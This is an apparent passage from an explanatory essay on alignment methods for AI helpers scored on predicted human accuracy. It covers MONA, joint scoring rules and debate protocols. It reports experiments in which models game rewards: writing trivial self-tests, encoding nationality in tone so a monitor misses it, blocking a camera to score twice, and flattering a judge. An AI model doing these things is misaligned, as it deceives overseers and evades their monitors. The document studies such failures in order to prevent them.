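Σ N(q) · a(q, h)

The helper that only changed the mix then scores 66%, the same as one that does nothing.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt illustrate the method with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push that person into the river. Ordinary training produces an agent that pushes the person in. If the score is calculated as if the person were still on the path, pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. But if the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. Similarly, a helper trained this way would still help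 Ana with an easy question if she happened to ask one.

It is hard to know how people's questions would have changed naturally. A developer could simulate the questions people would ask under a default helper they trust, apply a rule for how questions usually change, or assume that the mix stays as it started. Experiments alone generally can't establish effects that unfold over several steps, so the developer needs a simulation or extra assumptions. The weights also correct only for shifts between categories that the developer has defined. If the helper steers Ana from very hard questions to slightly less hard ones, and both count as "hard", the score still rises.

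The three researchers tested the method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built, treating readers' interests as delicate. All three ways of estimating the natural state reduced the change in readers' interests, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But interests still drifted, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because readers in the simulation always became more interested in what they saw. Removing a system's incentive to influence something therefore makes the system safe only if accidental influence is harmless.

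The researchers also chose not to treat readers' loyalty as delicate, because a site may fairly win loyal readers by serving them well. Loyalty changed as much as before. The same choice would leave a gap for a helper, which could still change the mix of people it serves by driving away those with hard questions.

### Myopic training with far-sighted approval

Another approach is to stop crediting the helper for anything that happens after its current reply. By itself, that also removes the helper's reason to prepare people for later questions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, try to solve this by having an overseer judge in advance how useful each action will be. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The system learns to maximise

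immediate reward + approval

for the current step, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning also adds the rewards of all later steps. The paper proves that a system trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It does still have an incentive to influence whoever gives the approval.

In the experiment closest to a helper choosing its own questions, a language model wrote the tests for its own code. Given a programming problem, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests. A second model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. Gemini then wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed. The researchers told Gemini that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement in training.

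Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on tests the researchers had held back. With MONA, which used the same feedback, the measured reward was lower but the programs did better on the held-back tests. This held across ten runs of each method. The experiment also supports using sealed questions, since the held-back tests revealed gaming that the model's own tests did not.

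In another experiment, the model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant using only its summary. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality did not detect this. With MONA, changing the applicant's nationality did not affect the decisions.

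The most important result for predicted human performance came when Farquhar, Varma and colleagues changed the source of the approval. They had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used the outcome as approval for the summary. The gaming returned, because the model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the copy. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on what actually happens.

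That is awkward for a scheme meant to reward results. In an earlier example, a full explanation gave Ana a 60% chance of answering the current question correctly and the same chance on the next one. Recommending an easier topic gave her 50% on the current question and 90% on the next. Suppose a human tutor reads each reply and gives 0.3 for an explanation that should help with later questions and nothing for the recommendation.

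| What the reward covers | Full explanation | Recommending an easier topic |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on both questions | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Accuracy now, plus the tutor's approval | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy now, plus predicted accuracy on the next question | 1.2 | 1.4 |

If the approval comes from a performance predictor, the helper is again rewarded for steering Ana to an easier question, because the predictor correctly forecasts that she will do well on it. Farquhar and colleagues raise the same concern about using a prediction market to supply approval in the loan experiment. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without telling anyone why.

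A third experiment used a small grid on which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole but could instead block the camera pointed at the hole and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the data the MONA researchers released and adds a trial in which trained classifiers supplied the approval.

| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
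|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath's runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals, and most used a single random seed. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that rarely accomplishes anything has few chances to cheat. But a helper's developer would probably have to rely on learned approval, and the trial provides no evidence yet that learned approval can replace perfect approval without a large loss of ability.

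MONA can't stop gaming that fits within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could write code that recognised each test and returned the expected output. A helper could also answer an easier version of Ana's question, or mislead her, in one reply. MONA also reduces performance, because the system won't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. The DeepMind researchers don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, but present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

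### Making forecasters compete

The remedies so far mainly restrain the helper, but joint scoring rules restrain the predictor when a developer uses its forecasts to choose what happens.

Suppose the developer asks the predictor how likely Ana is to be right after reading each of two explanations, then gives her the one with the higher forecast. She would actually be right 50% of the time with the first and 25% with the second. The developer scores only the forecast for the explanation she reads, using the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. Honest forecasts for both explanations score −0.69 on average. If the predictor instead forecasts 20% for the first explanation, Ana gets the second, and an honest forecast of 25% for that one scores −0.56 on average. The false forecast raises the predictor's score because it gives Ana the explanation that makes her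 more reliably wrong. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that with one forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can avoid this problem if the developer always picks the option with the best forecast.

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gets round the result with two or more forecasters. Each receives its own score minus the average score of the others:

score of forecaster i = s(i) − average of s(j) over all other forecasters j

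where s is an ordinary proper scoring rule. Influencing the choice of explanation now gains nothing. If both forecasters are honest about the explanation that Ana reads, their scores cancel out, however easy her performance is to predict.

Hudson pairs this with a rule that the developer uses the most favourable forecast for each explanation. If one predictor forecasts 20% for the first explanation and the other honestly forecasts 50%, Ana still gets the first. The dishonest predictor's expected score is −0.92 against its rival's −0.69, a net loss of about 0.22. A predictor that overstates, forecasting 80% for the second explanation, gets that explanation chosen but loses about 0.70 to an honest rival.

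The theorem shows that the developer ends up with the best option in any equilibrium, assuming all the forecasters know the true probabilities. It guarantees honesty only about the option the developer chooses, and forecasters have a weaker incentive to be honest about the rest. This matters for training a helper, which needs accurate forecasts for explanations that nobody reads. Hudson's solution is to occasionally choose at random among the options the developer would find acceptable. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric rule gives these incentives, so they are unlikely to arise by accident.

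Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes, designing the training so that forecasts could influence which action a simulated user took. Without competition, a model became very accurate about the actions it caused the user to take, but less accurate about actions in general, and the user's results stopped improving early. With competition, both accuracy and the user's results kept improving.

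Competition also reduced manipulation in a model that had already learned to manipulate. Having the model compete with an exact copy of itself worked about as well as training it on cases where its forecasts had no influence. Competition worked better when the two forecasts differed slightly, perhaps because the more accurate forecaster then gained from having its option chosen.

The rule doesn't protect against errors that the forecasters share. If both overrate a confident summary by 13 points, both score zero and the developer still chooses the summary. Forecasters built from similar models may make the same errors, so competition between them may give the developer little protection.

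### A combined design

Several of these remedies can be combined. Suppose a developer wants to train a helper for people who, like Ana, follow central banks. The developer collects questions that people asked before the helper existed and sets a fifth of them aside. In training, each participant gets a random question from the rest. The helper sees the question but can't influence which one is chosen. Its reward for each reply is the participant's predicted accuracy on that question plus a tutor's approval for explanations that should be useful later, and nothing that happens after the reply affects that reward.

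Two separately trained predictors compete to forecast how participants will do with each possible reply, and participants never see the forecasts. For one reply in a hundred, the developer tests a real person and uses the result to score the predictors and correct the helper's reward. The person sometimes gets a reply other than the one with the highest forecast, so the predictors also have to be accurate about those replies.

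The developer then chooses which version to release by testing people on the set-aside questions after their conversations with the helper have ended. This test would favor a version that teaches people over one that only steers them, even though the steering version would look better in live use.

This design would not stop a helper from teaching people the answer key's mistakes. If the key wrongly gives three as the answer to the rolling circle puzzle, a helper that confidently explains why the answer is three earns full reward, even though it writes only one reply and didn't choose the question. Both predictors learned from the same key, so they predict that Ana's answer will count as correct. The tutor approves if he shares the misconception. The questions set aside don't reveal the problem either, because the same experts wrote their answers.

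## Can debate work when people are wrong in unknown places?

If the experts who write an answer key and the people who take the tests share a mistake, training on people's accuracy rewards that mistake. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, accepts that people will make such mistakes in unknown places. He assumes a limit on how often people are wrong overall, rather than forecasting whether a person will be right about each question, and changes the rules of debate so that a winning argument has to hold up even if people make that many mistakes.

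The proposal is a short theoretical sketch with no experiments. Later theorems and trials concern debate, so they apply only by analogy to systems trained on people's accuracy.

### A limit on people's mistakes

Theorists of debate treat the person as an oracle, a source of answers that a procedure can use however they are produced. They also imagine a verifying procedure that would settle a hard question by asking people many small ones and combining the answers. Carrying out the whole procedure would require too many answers from people, but in a debate they answer only the few small questions that decide the dispute.

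Suppose the question is whether most of the 99 speeches central bankers gave this year pointed to a rate rise. The verifying procedure would have someone like Ana read every speech and take the majority. In a debate, one system, Alice, claims that most did. Her opponent, Bob, picks a speech he thinks she misdescribed, and Ana reads only that one.

In symbols, the human oracle is

H : X → ΔY

where X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers, since people don't always answer the same question in the same way. M(H) is the result of running the verifying procedure M on people's answers. Earlier theory assumes that this result is safe. Irving thinks that is a lot to ask, because M sees only the answers and would have to find other questions to get around a subject on which people are consistently wrong. He thinks developers are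 more likely to have a procedure that would be safe if people made no mistakes or only random ones. He therefore adds an assumption:

Pr(H is wrong about x) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

Here μ is a distribution over questions and ε is the limit, for example 1%. This single number replaces a separate forecast for every question. It covers only mistakes in unknown places, and Irving hopes that developers can deal with mistakes in known places by other means. A performance predictor could help with those if it can identify the questions that people tend to get wrong.

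### Letting Bob rewrite answers

Irving's rule gives Bob the power to overrule people. Bob chooses a classifier R, which marks each question 1 (reject) or 0 (accept). Whenever the procedure asks people a question that R rejects, Bob can replace their answer with any answer he likes. The limit on this power is

Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

Suppose μ covers only the 99 speeches, weighted equally, and ε is 5%. Bob can then rewrite four answers. If people say 66 speeches pointed to a rise, he can reduce the count to 62, which is still a majority, so Alice wins. If people say 52, he can reduce it to 48, which is not a majority, so she loses.

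This protects against mistakes. Suppose only 48 speeches really pointed to a rise, but people misread four others, so their answers put the count at 52. Bob can win by correcting those four answers. As long as people are wrong no more often than the assumption allows, he can correct every real mistake, so Alice can't win with a false claim that depends on them. But if the true count is 52 and people read every speech correctly, Bob can falsify four answers and still win. The rules allow both because nobody knows which answers are wrong.

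Irving concludes that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if some argument for her claim is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. With that much power, Bob will always find the most damaging answers to rewrite. If he can rewrite even one step, Alice can't win with an argument in which every step has to hold, such as a long proof.

### Which questions does the limit cover?

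The assumption depends heavily on μ. Suppose there are 10,000 natural questions, all equally common, and people are wrong about 100 of them, an error rate of 1%. If 80% of the debaters' queries are about those 100 questions, about 80% of the answers used in the debate are wrong, even though people's error rate on the natural questions is still 1%.

Irving warns that the natural and induced distributions can differ greatly in a debate, as they can with a helper. A helper gains from questions that people answer well, but a dishonest debater gains from those they get wrong in its favour.

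The choice also changes what Bob can do. Each of the 100 questions now receives 0.8% of the debate's queries, so a 1% limit measured against the induced distribution covers only one of them.

| Distribution used for the 1% limit | People's error rate | How many of the 100 answers Bob can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1%, so the assumption holds | All 100 |
| Induced | 80%, so the assumption fails | 1 |

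Raising ε to 80% for the induced distribution would satisfy the assumption again, but Bob could then rewrite 80% of the answers, and almost every argument would fail.

A developer could also limit how much the debaters concentrate their queries. If the debaters ask no question more than k times as often as it naturally comes up, people's error rate in the debate is at most kε. In the example k is 80, and limiting it to 5 would keep the error rate at or below 5%. But calculating k requires both the natural and the induced distribution. Irving points out that developers can get the induced distribution from the trained debaters' behaviour, but may not know the natural one. Whichever distribution they choose, the limit on people's errors remains an assumption.

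### A saved copy of Bob

Bob's classifier needs a verdict on every possible question, and there are far too many to write down. Irving's solution adapts cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy of its opponent, much as the arguer does in market making. The procedure has four steps:

1. Alice and Bob receive the main question.
2. The developer saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff. Given any small question, Cliff decides whether to reject people's answer to it. The developer resets Cliff after each decision, so that earlier decisions can't influence later ones.
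3. The developer draws questions from μ and checks that Cliff doesn't reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate, and Bob can set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

Cliff is fixed before the debate starts, so Bob can't change which answers he rejects once he sees how the argument is going. The check in the third step takes little work because nobody has to answer the questions, and about 800 of them are enough to tell a 2% rejection rate from a 1% limit with a margin of two standard errors.

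The unsolved difficulty is that before Alice makes any argument, Cliff has to be ready to decide which of the questions she might raise are the ones people get wrong. Irving suggests building Cliff up gradually as the debate moves from the main question to smaller ones, but doesn't know how. A natural approach would be to give each branch of the argument its own share of the rejections, but the same question can come up in two branches, so their shares can overlap.

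Real debaters also have limited computing power, so they can only take account of sets of questions that can be described efficiently. For instance, Bob could reject "every remark that the press misreported", but not an arbitrary list of a million questions. Irving's intuition was that something useful would still hold under these limits, but he wasn't confident.

### Wei Dai's objections

In a comment under the post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, asked how anyone would decide what ε should be. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify. But many of the questions people would have to answer have no answer key, so an experiment can't count the mistakes people make on them.

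Irving gave two replies. One was that spending more resources, such as larger teams with more expertise and time, sometimes produces more accurate answers. If developers also know μ, which he admits is hard, comparing ordinary answers with these better ones gives some idea of ε. However, the comparison misses any mistake both groups make. Suppose the expert team disagrees with ordinary judges on 3% of questions and is right each time, but both groups are wrong about another 2%. The ordinary judges' real error rate is 5%, but the measured rate is 3%.

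The other reply was to raise ε until the debates stopped making progress on some useful task, such as safety research, and then lower it slightly. Irving accepts that this isn't a great option, since it sets ε by what keeps developers competitive and not by what is safe. If people's real error rate were higher than the chosen ε, this method would not reveal it.

Dai's second objection was that a tiny set of errors may cover every question that matters. He imagined replacing people with an oracle that always correctly reports whether a computer program will eventually stop. The debate is about one program, and μ gives equal weight to all programs. The oracle's answers that bear on this program are a tiny fraction of all its answers, so Bob can reject every one of them, even though they are correct. Alice then can't win unless she can prove her claim without them.

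The same thing happens with the speeches if the questions about them are 99 of 10,000 equally common questions. That is 0.99% of the total, so with ε at 1%, Bob can rewrite every answer about the speeches. Alice loses even if all 99 speeches pointed to a rise and people read every one correctly. Dai asked whether he was right to assume that Bob chooses the classifier after seeing the main question. Bob does in the version with Cliff, because the developer makes the copy after the question arrives.

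Irving's replies deal only with how to set ε, so they don't answer this second objection, which is more serious than the first because it would apply even if developers knew ε exactly. Narrowing μ to the subject of the debate would help Alice by limiting Bob's power, since 1% of 99 speeches is less than one answer. But it would also make the assumption harder to believe, because people may be wrong about far more than 1% of a narrow subject. In the earlier example, all 100 mistakes could concern a single topic. Making Bob choose before he sees the main question would stop him from targeting it, but he would then have to anticipate people's mistakes on every subject.

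Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single error rate was too simple, because people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and a manipulator can make those mistakes predictable. He wanted AI systems to study the structure of people's errors and correct for it. His proposal is closer to a performance predictor than to Irving's limit, and it would require an accurate model of people's errors.

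### Prover-estimator debate

The work that Irving expected on debaters with limited computing power appeared a month later in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025). The paper addresses the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into parts so hard that nobody can find the false one. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that she is wrong, but no known method finds the factors efficiently. She divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that each one contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which.

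In prover-estimator debate, Bob doesn't have to say. He gives a probability for each of Alice's smaller claims, and she picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on smaller and smaller claims. In the last round, Alice's reward is

direction × (person's answer − Bob's probability)

where the direction is +1 if she said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high", and the person's answer is 1 for true and 0 for false. Suppose Bob gives each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true, and a person could check one of them directly. If Alice picks one at random and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, for an average of zero. Because she can't find the false claim either, she can't profit from having hidden it. Earlier rounds reward her for finding inconsistencies between Bob's successive estimates.

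This makes debate harder for an honest Alice, because Bob can defeat a fragile argument by doubting many of its parts slightly, so she needs a stable one. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρδ whenever each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most δ.

| Argument about the 99 speeches | Wrong answers needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 pointed to a rise, so most did | 17 of 66 | 3.9 |
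| 50 pointed to a rise, so most did | 1 of 50 | 50 |
| All 99 pointed to a rise | 1 of 99 | 99 |

The paper proves that if Alice has a stable argument and can answer every smaller question in it, training that reaches the right kind of equilibrium leads her to answer nearly all questions correctly. If she has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. The first version's main theorem contained an error caused by the definition of stability. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and corrected it, and the revised paper appeared in July 2026.

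Prover-estimator debate doesn't test or replace Irving's assumption, because the last round treats the person's answer as the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as an open problem and cite Irving's post. Stability helps with random errors, although they can still build up. If ρ is 4 and the argument has three levels, a 0.1% chance of error in each human answer could become a 6.4% chance of a wrong conclusion. Stability helps less with systematic errors, since people who share a misconception could misread 17 speeches as easily as one. Bowkis and colleagues similarly warn that debate may fail because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence.

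### Theory since 2025

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. Alice splits her claim into smaller ones and answers them all. Bob either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or picks one of her answers at random for the next round. If Alice falsely says that 66 speeches pointed to a rise when at most 49 did, at least 17 of her 66 answers are wrong, so Bob has at least a 26% chance of picking a wrong one.

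With ρ = 4 and three levels, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, so about 190 debates would catch it with 95% probability. If each claim had 99 parts, checking everything would take about 970,000 human answers. Honesty is also the best strategy on every individual question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees this only on average.

This protocol, too, counts people's final answers as correct.

 

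The paper also proves that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box, using only the answers people give, needs at least roughly ρ^d human answers to settle such a question, where d is the number of levels. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress needs some other kind of access to human judgement. They don't consider forecasts of where people go wrong, which might provide that access.

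*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) comes closest to Irving's assumption. It uses one AI system instead of two, and requires a procedure whose result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the answers it uses change. That fraction is of the procedure's own answers, not of all the questions in μ. With 99 speeches and a 5% limit, at most four answers can change, however many other questions exist, so Dai's second objection doesn't apply.

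But their protocols use this tolerance to catch a lying AI system by spot checks, and they too treat people's answers as the truth. If people's own mistakes used up 3 of the 5 percentage points, only 2 would be left for lies. With the simplest kind of spot check, a 95% chance of catching the system takes 59 checks if it falsified 5% of the answers, and 149 if it falsified 2%. The three researchers suggest making procedures more tolerant by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people. Neither would help much with a mistake that most people share.

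Using fewer human answers also makes each one matter more. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that a judge who never makes mistakes may need to inspect only about 20 bits to settle a debate about a million-bit input. A judge with an independent 1% chance of misjudging each bit would have an 18% chance of making at least one error across 20 bits. The paper leaves open how consulting human judgement would change the number of queries.

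### Trials with people and models

AISI's research agenda lists prover-estimator debate as untested and calls for trials with human participants. It also proposes experiments to test stability by measuring how much small changes in the inputs affect the outcome.

Researchers have continued to study human error with simpler debates. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgments on little-known scientific and technological developments. They had about half the judges start with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposing statements, one true and one false.

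| Judges and procedure | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one adviser arguing for one side | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate and weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% (not significant) |

Debate corrected some of people's false beliefs, but individual judges were still wrong 42% of the time, far above any useful value of ε. That figure doesn't measure ε, because the judges decided the whole dispute, whereas Irving's protocol would ask them smaller and presumably easier questions, and because the researchers chose topics that people were unlikely to know. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that improvement, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

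Carro and colleagues cite 2026 theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues, who show that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win and suggest diverse juries as a remedy. The gain from weighted voting fits that suggestion, but it doesn't show that a jury would correct a mistake all its members share.

People's errors may also depend on how the debaters argue. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a test of whether deliberate rhetorical strategies favour one side when the correct answer is known. If they do, an error rate measured on plainly worded natural questions would underestimate how often people err on questions written by a skilled debater.

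The best evidence that training can change a judge's error rate comes from models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a language model judged the debates that supplied the reward, and its verdicts matched the correct answers less closely as training went on. Adding a rebuttal partly made up for using a weaker judge, but the weaker judge's verdicts still got worse at a similar rate. Without an opponent, the trained model learned tricks such as announcing that the judge was convinced. If people responded to trained debaters in the same way, a value of ε measured before training would soon be out of date. Developers would have to keep measuring it on the questions that the current debaters ask, using cases with known answers.
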